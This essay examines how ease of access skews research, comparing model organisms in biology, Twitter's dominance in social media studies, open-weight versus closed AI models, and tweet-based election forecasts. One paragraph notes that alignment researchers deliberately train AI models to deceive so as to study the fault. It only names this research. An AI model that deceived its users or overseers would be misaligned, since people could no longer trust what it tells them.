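# How Ease of Access Skews Research on Social Media and AI Models

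## Model organisms and why researchers choose convenient subjects

Scientists often study a few systems closely and then apply what they learn to a much larger class. They choose those systems partly for ease of access and low cost. Social media researchers drew much of their evidence from Twitter (now X), which made its data easy to collect, although far more people used other platforms. In artificial intelligence (AI), outside researchers can download some models and examine their inner workings, but can use others only by sending requests to the company that runs them. Researchers overstudy a system when they give it attention out of proportion to its use or importance. This can cause knowledge skew, in which a literature's conclusions about a class of systems differ from what is true of the class because researchers studied only some of its members.

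Overstudying the most convenient member of a class does no harm if all the members behave alike. Biologists have argued for decades about how often they do, because much of what biologists know comes from a handful of species that are easy to keep.

### Flies, worms and mice

In *What's so special about model organisms?*, Ankeny and Leonelli (2011) describe model organisms in general terms as non-human species that biologists study extensively in the hope that the results will apply to other organisms, particularly more complex ones. The US National Institutes of Health recognises thirteen for biomedical research, including mice, rats, zebrafish, fruit flies, a nematode worm and a small weed called thale cress.

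These species share mostly practical advantages. They are small, mature quickly, have many offspring and survive captivity, and geneticists can alter their genes without much trouble. A geneticist can follow a trait through ten generations of flies in months, while a single generation of the frog *Xenopus*, which embryologists like for other reasons, takes nearly three years. Some of the choices were close to accidental, as researchers took up mice, rats and frogs partly because the animals were already in the building.

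An older rule of thumb comes from the physiologist August Krogh, who wrote in 1929 that for many problems there is some animal on which they can be studied most conveniently. Krogh advised starting with the question and then looking for the animal. Biologists who use a model organism start with the animal instead, and use it to study questions about genetics, development, disease and ageing.

Researchers have good reasons to concentrate on a few species. Each community breeds a standard strain with as little variation as possible, so that laboratories on different continents can experiment on nearly identical organisms. Stock centres distribute the strains, and shared databases such as FlyBase and WormBase collect the findings. Each result makes the next one easier to obtain. Alfred and Baldwin (2015), in *The Natural History of Model Organisms*, credit work on the fruit fly and the bacterium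 *E. coli* with landmark discoveries about heredity, the genetic code and the copying of DNA. A field that spread its effort evenly over ten thousand species would probably have taken longer to make these discoveries.

The same investment makes it hard for biologists to switch to other species. Ankeny and Leonelli report that competition for grants pushes them either to work on the established species or to justify using another by calling it a model organism too.

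### Why the convenient species are unusual

The best-known criticism comes from the biologist Jessica Bolker. In *Model systems in developmental biology* (1995), she argued that the few species biologists study are not close to a random sample, because the traits that make a species convenient, such as speed and small size, evolve together with other traits. Developmental biologists who select for convenience therefore end up with species whose development is rapid and highly canalized, meaning that it reaches the same outcome regardless of the environment. In Bolker's view, this affects both which data biologists collect and which aspects of development they think important.

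The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci (2014) points out in *Big Questions for Social Media Big Data* that a fly that develops the same way in every bottle is excellent for studying what genes do but poor for studying what the environment does. A science that relies on such flies may therefore give genes too much credit. Alfred and Baldwin add examples from the wild. Fruit flies and nematodes live on rotting food and breed very fast while it lasts. They largely escape the predators and competitors that slower species have to adapt to, so researchers can learn little from them about such adaptation. Thale cress doesn't form the partnership with mycorrhizal soil fungi that most land plants rely on, so a botanist who studied only thale cress would never come across it.

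But much of biology is the same across species. Perlman (2016), in *Mouse models of human disease*, gives what seems the right test for when findings will transfer. Findings about processes that arose before two lineages split, and that both have kept, will transfer from one species to the other. Findings about features that evolved after the split, or that are still evolving quickly, often will not. Immunologists learned from mice how the body generates and regulates antibodies, which depends on mechanisms that date back to early jawed fish. Mice have been a much worse guide to immunological disease, since mice and humans have each spent some 85 million years adapting to their own pathogens.

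### McClintock's maize

Critics of model organisms often cite Barbara McClintock, who discovered in the 1940s that some genes move within the genome. Her case supports their argument, but less clearly than they tend to assume.

Maize suited McClintock's work because she could see the evidence with the naked eye. *Barbara McClintock and the Discovery of Jumping Genes (Transposons)* (Pray and Zhaurova, 2008) explains that every kernel is a separate offspring, so one ear displays hundreds of results. McClintock bred kernels that carried a gene variant that blocks colour. Many were colourless, as expected, but others had brown spots. She inferred that in some cells a chromosome had broken at a particular site, which she named *Ds*, and that those cells had lost the blocking variant along with the broken piece. Earlier breaks left larger spots because the affected cells went on to divide more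 times. Further crosses showed that *Ds* could move to other places on the chromosomes. Biologists now call such sequences transposable elements, or jumping genes.

Tufekci concludes from this that other scientists disbelieved McClintock partly because maize was not a model organism, and that the more accepted species would not have revealed the mechanism. The first conclusion does not hold up. Pray and Zhaurova, whom Tufekci cites for it, call maize a model organism. They do say that acceptance came slowly, but Comfort's *The Real Point is Control* (1999), which draws on archives, interviews and papers of the time, found that maize and bacterial geneticists accepted transposition at once. They rejected McClintock's much larger theory that movable elements control how an organism develops. In her notes for the 1983 Nobel ceremony, quoted in the National Library of Medicine's *The McClintock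 Renaissance and the Nobel Prize, 1978-1992*, McClintock recalled her surprise at how unacceptable others found the phenomenon. The Library takes "the phenomenon" to mean her controlling elements, which fits Comfort's account.

The second lesson still holds, but less strongly. According to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), evidence of mobile DNA in bacteria began to accumulate in the late 1960s. Bacteria are among the most common laboratory subjects, so researchers did eventually find mobile DNA in a favoured organism, about twenty years after its discovery in maize.

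Geneticists would not have discovered the P element, a jumping gene in fruit flies, by studying only their long-established laboratory strains. *Mechanism and regulation of P element transposition* (Ghanim, Rio and Teixeira, 2020) describes how population geneticists in the mid-1970s mated wild males with females from strains kept in laboratories since the early 1900s. Many of the offspring were sterile, with high rates of mutation and rearranged chromosomes, because the wild flies carried the P element and the laboratory females lacked it. The gene had probably entered the species from another fly species early in the twentieth century, then spread through wild populations while the laboratory strains were isolated from them.

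### Two kinds of skew

The P element and the missing fungi of thale cress both reveal gaps in what convenient subjects can show, but the gaps call for different remedies. Geneticists closed the first by catching fresh flies of the same species. It was sample-level skew, which arises when the individuals under study differ from the population of interest. The second is mechanism-level skew, which arises when the system itself works differently from the others, so collecting more thale cress, from anywhere, cannot correct it. Tufekci makes this distinction to apply it to Twitter, where a perfectly representative sample of adults would still show only how adults behave on Twitter.

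Sample-level skew is familiar from opinion polling, and statisticians have standard corrections for it. Mechanism-level skew is harder to detect from within a literature, because studies of the favoured system may all agree. Detecting it requires measuring a second system and comparing the results.

### Do mice mimic human inflammation?

Inflammation research is one of the most common uses of laboratory mice. By 2013, drug developers had run nearly 150 clinical trials of agents to block the inflammatory response in critically ill patients, and every trial had failed. In *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013) tested whether the mice used in this research respond to injury as people do. They measured gene activity in white blood cells from 167 patients with severe trauma, 244 with burns and four volunteers given a small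 dose of bacterial toxin, and from mice with corresponding injuries.

The researchers took the genes whose activity changed markedly in the human patients and volunteers, 4,918 of which had a measured mouse counterpart, and compared the size of the changes. The agreement between human trauma and human burns was very close, with an R² of 0.91 on a scale from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). The R² between any human condition and any mouse model was at most 0.09. The mouse genes changed in the same direction as the human ones between 47 and 63 percent of the time, where chance would give 50. Gene activity returned towards normal within hours or days in mice, but took one to six months or more in patients.

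Takao and Miyakawa (2015) reanalysed the same data in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases*. They found rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.68, with 77 to 93 percent of genes changing in the same direction in both species.

The main reason for the reversal is the choice of genes. Seok and colleagues kept every gene that changed in humans, whatever it did in mice, while Takao and Miyakawa kept only genes that changed significantly in both species. In a hypothetical case, 100 genes become more active in patients. In mice, 40 of them also become more active and the other 60 vary only randomly. The first method counts all 100 genes. The 40 agree and about half of the other 60 agree by chance, so the score is about 70 percent. The second method drops the 60, so the same mouse data score 100 percent.

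A smaller part of the contrast comes from the units. Seok and colleagues reported R². A press release from Miyakawa's university, which Medical Xpress (2014) carried under the paper's title, compared the two analyses using R, the unsquared correlation. Measured by R, the original result was 0.14 to 0.28 and the new one 0.36 to 0.59. Squaring the new figures gives about 0.13 to 0.35, which is a real improvement on 0.09 but much weaker than most readers would expect from "greatly mimic".

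So one paper tests whether a gene that responds in patients also responds in mice, while the other tests whether genes that respond in both species respond alike. The first question matters more to someone who wants to test a drug against a target known from patients, because a mouse in which the target doesn't respond is useless for that test. According to the press release, including genes that changed in only one species hides a real correlation. That criticism is fair if the aim is to find shared biology. It is less persuasive as a defence of mouse models in general, because a model can fail when a gene that responds in patients doesn't respond in mice.

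A third analysis, *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research* (Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues, 2016), reached a result between the other two. It first extended Takao and Miyakawa's method to more of the datasets and found significant correlations in 121 of 137 comparisons, too many for the method to separate good mouse models from bad ones. It then compared whole inflammatory pathways, using all the measured activity instead of selecting individual genes. This time, 96 percent of comparisons between human datasets were significant, as were 57 percent of those between humans and mice and 47 percent of those between mouse datasets. Mice with a *Staphylococcus aureus* infection or a punctured gut matched most of the human studies well. Mice given bacterial toxin by stomach tube, or pneumonia bacteria through the windpipe, did not match at all.

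If mouse experiments agree with each other less often than they agree with human data, then treating "the mouse" as a single model is too coarse. Whether a result transfers to humans can depend on how researchers made the mouse ill.

### A simple formula for the skew

An example with invented numbers makes it clearer when overstudy matters. Suppose a class consists of three systems, and a design change alters people's behaviour by a different number of percentage points in each.

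| System | Share of studies | Share of use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 8 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 |

The literature's average is the sum of study share times effect:

(0.5 × 8) + (0.3 × 4) + (0.2 × 2) = 5.6

The target, meaning the average effect across the systems as people actually use them, is the sum of use share times effect:

(0.1 × 8) + (0.4 × 4) + (0.5 × 2) = 3.4

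The skew is the difference, 2.2. Someone who read the whole literature and trusted its average would overestimate the effect by roughly two thirds.

Collecting more data from system A does not reduce the skew. A hundred times as many observations would shrink the margin of error around the estimate of 8 about tenfold but leave the skew at 2.2. If the extra data come from additional studies that raise A's share to 0.7 and reduce the shares of B and C in proportion to 0.18 and 0.12, the literature's average rises to 6.56 and the skew to 3.16. Skew requires both unequal attention and unequal effects. If the effect were 4 in all three systems, both averages would be 4 whatever the study shares, because each set of shares adds up to 1.

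Sample-level skew affects the sum differently, by making one of the effects wrong. Suppose researchers measured 8 in system A only because they had observed unusually active users, and the figure for all of A's users is 6. The true target is then 3.2, and the literature's average of 5.6 is too high by 2.4. Better sampling within A would lower the literature's average to 4.6, removing 1.0 of the error. The remaining 1.4 comes from differences between the systems, and researchers can remove it only with knowledge of B and C.

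That knowledge may take fairly little work to get. With one proper measurement each of B and C, a reader can apply the use shares and recover the target. If nobody has studied C, reweighting can't recover it. The choice of weights is also debatable. Weighting by use suits a question about the typical user, but a rarely used system that could do great damage may deserve more weight than its share of use.

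### Access to AI models

A language model is a program that generates text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on examples. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and then run, inspect and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. If the developer has released the model, outsiders can use it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a program request data from a platform or answers from a model. Otherwise, they have no access to it. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, whether or not they have been released.

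Developers often release related models under one family name, such as OpenAI's GPT, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Models in the same family tend to share much of their training, so testing a finding on five Qwen models is a weaker test than testing it on models from five developers.

How much access researchers need depends on the experiment. Prompting requires the least, because researchers only send the model text and read its reply, which they can do with any model open to the public. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples, which changes its weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model, but researchers can fine-tune a closed one only if the developer sells that service through its API, and the developer decides which models and examples are allowed. To inspect a model's internals, researchers read its weights and the intermediate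 values it computes as it processes text, or alter those values and see how the output changes. They need the weights themselves for this, so outsiders can normally do it only with open-weight models. A study of how models represent medical facts internally therefore usually has to leave out closed models, even though a survey of how models answer medical questions could include them.

Small open-weight models have several of the fruit fly's advantages. They are cheap to run, a laboratory can retrain one many times in a week, and everyone can work on identical copies that will be the same in five years. A developer can change or withdraw a closed model, after which nobody outside the company can repeat earlier experiments on it. Both kinds of skew are possible with models too. A researcher who tests a model on exam questions when the public mostly wants help with emails has a sample-level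 problem. If a small model uses a different internal process from a large one to solve the same task, the problem is at the level of mechanism, and more test questions will not fix it. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether the traits that make a model convenient also make it unusual, as Bolker argued for animals.

The term "model organism" can cause confusion because it has two meanings. By extension from biology, it can mean any system that a field studies as a stand-in for a wider class, as Twitter was. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, use it to mean an AI model that they have deliberately trained to have a bad property, such as a tendency to deceive, so that they can study that property. The nearest biological parallel is a strain of mouse bred to get cancer. Perlman warns that cancer in such strains may differ from cancer in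 wild mice as well as in people, and a similar doubt applies to a fault deliberately trained into an AI model.

The same AI model can be a model organism in both senses. A team that wants to study a deceptive model may well train one from an open-weight model that the rest of the field already uses. Researchers can learn much about AI in general from the result only if the trained-in fault resembles one that would arise by itself and what is true of that model family is also true of others.

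## Twitter as the standard subject of social media research

Twitter is a service for publishing short messages, which were limited to 140 characters until 2017. Users follow other accounts, retweet messages to pass them on to their own followers, and add hashtags such as #jan25 to mark a message's topic. In 2014 Tufekci argued that Twitter had become a standard subject for social media researchers, as the fruit fly is for geneticists.

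Her main evidence was the 2013 programme of ICWSM, a leading conference on social media. Almost half of its 72 full papers relied mainly or entirely on Twitter data. About 5 percent (three or four papers) studied Facebook, the largest platform, and nearly all of those had co-authors who worked there. One conference in one year is thin evidence, but Saha and Chandrasekharan (2026) found a similar share over a longer period in *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)*. They searched the titles and abstracts of 2,139 contributions to the same conference, and 45.7 percent of those from 2012 to 2016 mentioned Twitter.

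### Why researchers chose Twitter

Tufekci's explanation is mostly practical. Apart from direct messages and a small number of private accounts, everything on Twitter was visible on the open internet. She cites estimates that fewer than 10 percent of Twitter users had private profiles, compared with more than half of Facebook users. Researchers could also collect millions of tweets through Twitter's APIs. In *Sampling Twitter users for social science research*, Vicente (2023) attributes Twitter's popularity with social scientists to these APIs. Facebook's API covered public pages, but hardly anyone except the company's own data scientists could access the rest.

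Tweets were also easy to analyse. A Twitter profile was wholly public or wholly private, while Facebook users could choose who saw each post, so an outsider saw an unknown fraction of what they had written. Tweets were short, and researchers had only a few actions to count, mainly retweets, hashtags and mentions of other users. A researcher could draw a network of thousands of people from little more than a list of who had retweeted whom.

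Convenience was probably not the only reason researchers studied Twitter. In *Loud, influential, and hyped* (2018), published by the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, Jonas Kaiser suggests that academics and journalists also paid attention to Twitter because they and their colleagues were on it.

Özkula, Reilly and Hayes (2022), in *Easy data, same old platforms?*, tested the convenience explanation on 315 journal articles about digital activism from 2011 to 2018. Traditional methods such as interviews and surveys were more common than collecting posts with software, and 117 of the articles used only traditional methods. Even so, Twitter was the most studied platform, and studies of hashtags on Twitter alone were one of the field's typical designs. Easy access to data therefore doesn't explain how most of these researchers chose their methods, though it may well explain why those who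 did collect posts so often chose Twitter.

### Links from the Arab Spring

Each platform's affordances, the things it makes easy or possible, influence what people do there. Twitter's short messages and light interface worked on a basic phone with a poor connection, which made it a natural choice during a demonstration. Its posts were public and quickly gave way to newer ones. Facebook and the blogging site LiveJournal had more room for long texts and for conversations that developed over days.

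One-way following is the affordance that matters most to Tufekci's argument. On Facebook, two people become friends only if both agree, so most links join people who already have some connection. On Twitter, a journalist in London could follow a protester in Cairo who had never heard of her. This makes it easier to form links between groups that otherwise have little contact, so a researcher looking for people or messages that bridge such groups is more likely to find them on Twitter.

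Tufekci applies this to Aday and colleagues' 2012 study of the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in Tunisia in late 2010 and spread across the Arab world. They counted clicks on links that people had shortened with bit.ly and tweeted with the uprisings' hashtags, and found that more clicks came from outside the region than from inside it. They concluded that new media using such links were more likely to spread information outside the region than within it, and so Twitter had served as a bridge to the outside world.

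Tufekci accepts the finding but warns against overgeneralizing from it in three ways. The result depends on features that other platforms lacked, so it doesn't show that social media as a whole acted as a bridge. It also doesn't show that bridging was the main use of social media in the uprisings. People in the region moved between Facebook, Twitter, television, text messages, phone calls and conversation, and a study of tweeted links could not capture most of that. Finally, the study left out every tweet without a bit.ly link, so it can't establish that bridging was all Twitter did.

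Leaving out those tweets caused a sample-level skew, which Aday and colleagues could have reduced by collecting them. Treating their result as true of all social media would be a mechanism-level error.

She also questions how to read the click counts. Egypt had about 80 million people, roughly 1 percent of the world's population, so any Egyptian story of global interest could easily draw more clicks from abroad than from home. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of Egyptians and 0.2 percent of everybody else click on a link. There would be 4 million clicks inside Egypt and about 14 million outside. Most of the clicks would be foreign, yet an Egyptian would be 25 times as likely to click as a foreigner. Someone who wanted to know whether the links mattered inside Egypt would therefore need the rate per person, because the raw count shows only where the audience was.

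### The Gezi Park hashtags

Protests over Gezi Park in Istanbul began in late May 2013. Use of the twenty most common protest hashtags rose steeply on 30 May and had fallen away by 3 June. Anyone who looked only at a chart of those hashtags would conclude that the protests had died down, or at least that people had stopped tweeting about them.

Both conclusions are wrong. Tufekci interviewed hundreds of protesters on the ground and followed hundreds of active participants online. The protests intensified after 3 June, and people kept tweeting about them so much that some feeds contained almost nothing else, but they stopped adding the hashtags. Once everyone knew the topic, a hashtag added no information and used up some of the 140 characters. Protesters also saw hashtags as a way to draw attention to a subject, and this one already had all the attention it could get.

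The same thing happened on a smaller scale that August, when the local municipality painted a rainbow-coloured staircase near the park grey. The hashtag #direnmerdiven, roughly "occupy stairs", trended briefly and vanished. Over the following week, people painted hundreds of staircases across Turkey, perhaps thousands, but almost all of the users Tufekci was monitoring kept discussing the stairs without the hashtag, so none of this appeared in the hashtag data.

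The Gezi case is about sampling, so it supports a narrower criticism than the Arab Spring links do. Tweets with a hashtag were a poor sample of tweets about the protest, and the sample got worse as the protest grew. A better sample was available on Twitter. Tufekci recommends using the hashtag to find people and then collecting everything they post, because they will probably stop using the hashtag.

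Different hashtags also attract different people. When Tufekci sampled tweets marked #jan25, named for the date of the first large Egyptian protest, about 99 in 100 supported the revolution and one was neutral. Under #Bahrain, about 80 in 100 supported that country's uprising, 15 strongly opposed it and five were neutral. A study of whether angry messages spread faster than calm ones might get different results from the two hashtags. And because researchers mostly build datasets from hashtags that became famous, they learn little about the many that didn't.

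Retweets, which are also easy to count, have a similar problem. Two of the best-known early studies of Twitter used them to measure popularity or influence. But during the Gezi protests, the mayor of Ankara argued with protesters on Twitter and got thousands of retweets, many from opponents who wanted to mock him. Other users discussed people by posting screenshots of their tweets, which leave no retweet, mention or link for a program to find. Tufekci found more than 300 uses of such screenshots in a single hour among some 200 Turkish users. She chose those users deliberately and in a politically tense country, so the figure can't be applied to Twitter in general. Together, though, these examples show that researchers who map a network from retweets can miss much of the argument and mistake some of the rest for agreement.

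### How much research relies on Twitter

The best measurement of the imbalance comes from *A systematic review of social science studies analyzing social media data, 2010-2024*, in which Yang and colleagues (2026) set out to identify the platforms that had supplied the data. Saha and Chandrasekharan had counted papers that mention a platform in the title or abstract, but a paper can mention a platform without using any of that platform's data.

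They selected 59 journals with high citation rankings in communication, economics, political science, psychology, sociology and interdisciplinary science. A search of the journals' nearly 860,000 published items for eight platform names returned 27,951 papers, from which the researchers drew a stratified sample of 5,218. They then checked whether each sampled paper was an empirical study and, if so, which platforms its data came from.

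Six people developed the coding scheme and checked how closely they agreed. The researchers then gave the same task to three large language models and compared their answers with the human coders' answers. OpenAI's o4-mini matched the human coders in every case on whether a paper was empirical, and in at least 91 percent of cases on which platforms it studied, so the researchers used it to code the whole sample. To estimate totals, they weighted each paper by the fraction sampled from its journal that year, so that if they had sampled one in five of the matching papers, each counted as five.

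Twitter supplied data for 50.86 percent of the empirical papers, Facebook for 36.28 percent, YouTube for 17.11 percent and Reddit for 5.66 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some papers used several platforms. Coding errors of up to 9 percent could change these shares, but could hardly account for the 34-point gap between Twitter and YouTube.

About 21 percent of Americans use Twitter and about 84 percent use YouTube. Twitter's share of the papers is about 2.4 times the share of Americans who use it, while YouTube's share of the papers is about a fifth of the share who use it. Twitter has about twelve times as many papers per American user as YouTube.

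Kaiser made a cruder comparison using worldwide figures. For each platform, he counted the academic publications from 2016 with its name in the title and compared that count with its number of active users in 2017. The last column here shows one divided by the other.

| Platform | Publications, 2016 | Active users, 2017 | Publications per 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | almost 900 | 330 million | about 270 |
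| Instagram | about 50 | 800 million | about 6 |
| WhatsApp | about 50 | 1.3 billion | about 4 |

WhatsApp is a private messaging service, so collecting its messages at scale was almost impossible. YouTube's omission is more puzzling, because its videos are public and it has an API. One reason may be that the API works badly for research. According to the literature overview *Computational Social Science Methods*, Rieder's 2025 study of YouTube's search API found that identical queries return inconsistent results and that coverage gets much worse with time. Video is also harder to analyse than text. According to the same overview, methods for detecting coordinated accounts, which mostly compare texts, don't transfer cleanly to TikTok.

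Perhaps the most important figure in the review by Yang and colleagues is that 82.59 percent of the empirical papers used a single platform. At most about 17 percent could therefore have detected mechanism-level skew.

Some fields relied on Twitter even more heavily. *Surveillance of communicable diseases using social media* covers 23 studies from 2010 to 2019 that tried to track illnesses such as influenza through posts. Twenty used Twitter and two used Weibo, a similar Chinese service. Of the 36 studies in *What methods are used to examine representation of mental ill-health*, 22 used Twitter, five Weibo, four YouTube and one TikTok. These reviews are small, but the pattern matters for health because a tool that works on one platform's posts may miss ill people who post elsewhere or not at all.

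Urban researchers spread their work across more platforms. Smith, Gould and Manley (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of Twitter Data in Urban Analytics*, found 76 platforms in 1,409 papers. Twitter accounted for 35.7 percent and Weibo for 15.5 percent, followed by Instagram, Foursquare, Flickr and Facebook at 6 or 7 percent each. The choice of platform depended partly on the research question. Studies of how people perceive parks and tourist sights often used Flickr, Instagram or Foursquare, which offered photographs with a location attached.

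Some reviews overstate Twitter's share because of how they search for studies. Cortis and Davis (2020), in *Over a Decade of Social Opinion Mining*, reviewed 485 studies that extract opinions from posts. Two of their 13 search terms contained the word "Twitter" and none named any other platform. They justified this by noting that most work in the field already targeted microblogs and social networks, particularly Twitter. Even if so, such a search will find Twitter studies more readily than studies of anything else. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by searching for eight platforms by name, although they would still have missed studies of other platforms. *Facebook Is "For Old People"—So Why Are We Still Studying It the Most?* (2025) ranks Facebook, not Twitter, as the most studied platform.

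These counts can't establish that the literature's conclusions are wrong, because they measure only how much attention researchers give each platform, not whether people argue, share news and form groups differently on other platforms.

### The case for studying one platform

Tufekci thinks Twitter was worth studying. She had long been involved in the ICWSM conference herself, and says her complaint is about the concentration of attention on Twitter, not the quality of any one paper. She thinks a large community working on the same platform can produce illuminating results by sharing datasets, tools and problems, as fly geneticists do. For some subjects, Twitter was arguably the only practical source. Her example is ideological polarisation among Syrians on Twitter, which outsiders could hardly have studied by survey during a civil war.

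The history of ICWSM offers some support for this defence. Because so many people relied on Twitter's free sample of tweets, it was worth checking, and in 2013 Morstatter and colleagues compared it with the complete stream. Cha and colleagues had already shown in 2010 that having many followers is different from getting many retweets or mentions. In 2015 Metaxas and colleagues surveyed users about what they meant by a retweet. Researchers who had divided their effort among twenty platforms might not have found the faults in their data and measures so soon. But all of these checks took place within Twitter, so they improved the measurements of Twitter and could not show whether people behave differently elsewhere.

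User numbers are also only one way to decide how much attention a platform deserves. Kaiser, who thinks academics overestimate Twitter, concedes that many of the world's most important politicians and journalists were on it, and that the White House treated President Trump's tweets as official statements. Twitter may have been the best place to study how reporters find stories, but it was a much weaker choice for studying how most people come across false news. *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (2025), a paper from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, observes that the vast majority of research on misinformation is about platforms with feeds, like Twitter and Facebook, although in much of the world misinformation often arrives through WhatsApp.

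Before Brazil's 2022 presidential election, researchers ran an experiment that reduced participants' exposure to possible misinformation on WhatsApp. Those participants recalled significantly fewer of the false rumours then in circulation, but were no better at telling what was true. Researchers can measure both outcomes by asking people, without any data from the company. Such studies cost more than downloading tweets, which is presumably why they are less common.

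Tufekci's defence is conditional on authors saying how the platform's design could have produced their result and remembering that people also get information from sources the platform doesn't record. Otherwise, she writes, single-platform research can resemble looking for lost keys under the light. Her position is reasonable, but it relies on individual authors to qualify their findings, and those qualifications don't give the field any evidence about platforms that nobody studied.

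### After the data became expensive

Access to both favoured platforms has shrunk. Özkula and colleagues note that changes to social media APIs after the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the misuse of Facebook users' data, left Twitter as the easiest platform to study. In 2023 Twitter began charging for access to its data. Smith and colleagues report that the number of tweets anyone could collect for free fell from 500,000 a month to 1,500, while a million a month cost $5,000. One of the urban studies they cite used 11 million tweets, which would take eleven months and $55,000 to collect at that rate. Another used 275 million, which would take almost 23 years. Larger projects could negotiate a price. The review *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) adds that Twitter threatened to sue researchers who did not delete the datasets they already had. It says research on the platform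 is now limited to old datasets, which become less relevant as Twitter changes.

Yang and colleagues found that empirical research on social media more than tripled between 2010 and the early 2020s, then levelled off and declined between 2022 and 2024. Papers using Twitter and Facebook accounted for the drop, while YouTube and TikTok gained. The researchers link the decline to the closure of the APIs.

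The timing suggests that the 2023 price rise is only part of the explanation. It can't have caused a fall in 2022, especially since papers usually appear a year or more after their authors collect the data. In urban research, the publication rate for social media studies began to fall in 2021. Covid-19 was the most common topic in the papers that Yang and colleagues reviewed, so some of the decline may be the end of a rush of pandemic studies. Smith and colleagues leave the cause open and mention waning interest in Twitter as another possibility.

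In urban research, attention has spread out, with Weibo and a mixed group of smaller platforms gaining the most. At ICWSM, it has moved mainly to Reddit, a collection of mostly public discussion forums. Saha and Chandrasekharan found that the share of contributions mentioning Twitter fell from 45.7 percent in 2012–2016 to 24.8 percent in 2022–2026, while the share mentioning Reddit rose from 1.2 to 15.4 percent. In 2026, about 16 percent of contributions mentioned each platform. Mastodon and Bluesky, which many people tried after leaving Twitter, each appeared in three contributions that year.

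The conference had seen a similar shift away from blogs, which 35.2 percent of contributions mentioned between 2007 and 2011 but fewer than 1 percent did by 2022–2026. Blogs, Twitter and Reddit all consist largely of public text. Pushshift, a large archive of Reddit posts that its creators described at the 2020 conference, also made Reddit easier to study. The move from Twitter to Reddit therefore looks more like a switch between convenient subjects than a broadening of the field, although two platforms at 16 percent are an improvement on one at 46 percent.

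Twitter's share has also fallen because many contributors to the conference now write about AI. Terms for language models or generative AI appeared in 23 of 161 contributions in 2024 and in 61 of 186 in 2026, about twice as many as mentioned either Twitter or Reddit.

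## What tweets can say about public opinion

Researchers who collected tweets often wanted to know what the wider public thought about a politician, a product or a disease. They can check election forecasts against the official results, which makes forecasting a good test of sample-level skew, the error that arises when the people studied differ from the population of interest.

### The German election of 2009

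For *Predicting Elections with Twitter* (2010), Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues collected 104,003 tweets, posted between 13 August and 19 September 2009, that named one of six parties in the German parliament or one of their leading politicians. They used each party's share of the party mentions to forecast its share of the vote in the election on 27 September. The forecasts were wrong by 1.65 percentage points on average, close to the accuracy of the polls, and put the six parties in the right order.

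This was surprising, because the people tweeting were clearly not typical Germans, and 4 percent of them had written more than 40 percent of the messages. Tumasjan and colleagues suggested that the large number of participants might have made the tweets more representative overall, but adding participants doesn't do that if the same kinds of people keep joining.

*Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009* (Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen, 2011) repeated the exercise with a larger, separately collected set of tweets from the same weeks. With the same six parties, the average error was 1.51 points, slightly lower than in the original. The paper then added the Pirate Party, a small party with a strong online following.

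| Party | Share of votes (%) | Share of mentions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CDU | 28.4 | 18.6 |
| SPD | 24.0 | 14.7 |
| FDP | 15.2 | 11.2 |
| The Left | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| Greens | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| CSU | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| Pirate Party | 2.1 | 34.8 |

The average error rose to more than 9 points, and the forecast winner was a party that hardly anyone had voted for.

Counting tweets is not an independent method if forecasters need polls to decide which parties to count. The obvious defence for leaving out the Pirates is that everyone knew they would not enter parliament, but Jungherr and colleagues answer that people probably knew this from polls.

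The error also depended on which dates were included. Tumasjan and colleagues stopped collecting tweets eight days before the election and did not explain why. When Jungherr and colleagues extended the period to election day, again with only the six parties, the error rose from 1.51 to 2.13 points. When they used only tweets from 17 to 19 September, it was 3.34 points.

Even an error of 3.34 points is slightly better than the 3.75 points from assuming that every party would repeat its previous result, so mentions of the established parties may have carried some information about their votes. But nobody had a rule, before the election, for choosing the parties and dates that worked. Tumasjan and colleagues later replied that tweets should complement polls, not replace them, and that forecasting had not been their main finding.

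### Forecasts made after the event

The 3.75 figure comes from *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* (Gayo-Avello, 2012), which reviewed the attempts made up to then. Every paper it covered was published after the election it claimed to predict. Researchers who already know the result can try several periods, parties and ways of counting tweets, and are more likely to publish the version that fits.

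Half of 14 attempts to predict election winners from tweets were successful. That is a poor record in the United States, where the sitting candidate wins about nine times in ten. Picking the winner is also a crude measure of success. In Kentucky's 2010 Senate race, counting tweets gave the right winner but an average error of 39.6 points, while in California a different method gave the wrong winner but an error of only 6.3 points.

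Gayo-Avello therefore compared the size of the errors with those from simply repeating the last election's result. These are the average errors in percentage points:

| Election | Repeating the last result | Counting tweets |
|---|---|---|
| US president, 2008 (selected states) | 5.86 | 15.87 |
| Germany, 2009 | 3.75 | 1.65 |
| US races, 2010 | 8.85 | 17.12 |
| Ireland, 2011 | 6.26 | 5.58 |
| Singapore, 2011 | 3.36 | 5.23 |
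| Dutch senate, 2011 | 2.38 | 0.89 |

Counting tweets came out ahead in three of six elections, by about 2 points at most. In its two failures in the United States, it fell behind by 8 and 10 points.

Some researchers tried sentiment analysis instead, using software to label each tweet as positive or negative, mostly from lists of words. This did better than counting in both American cases. But when Gayo-Avello tested such a classifier on people who had announced their 2008 vote on Twitter, its accuracy was uneven. It was right about 88.8 percent of the people it assigned to Obama and 17.7 percent of those it assigned to McCain. Mistakes this lopsided don't cancel out over many tweets, as supporters of the method had hoped they would. Simple methods of this kind predicted that Obama would win every state Gayo-Avello examined, including Texas, which McCain won.

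His companion survey from the same year, *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter*, bluntly advises anyone with a working method to predict an election that hasn't happened yet, since there are elections virtually all the time.

### Who has an account

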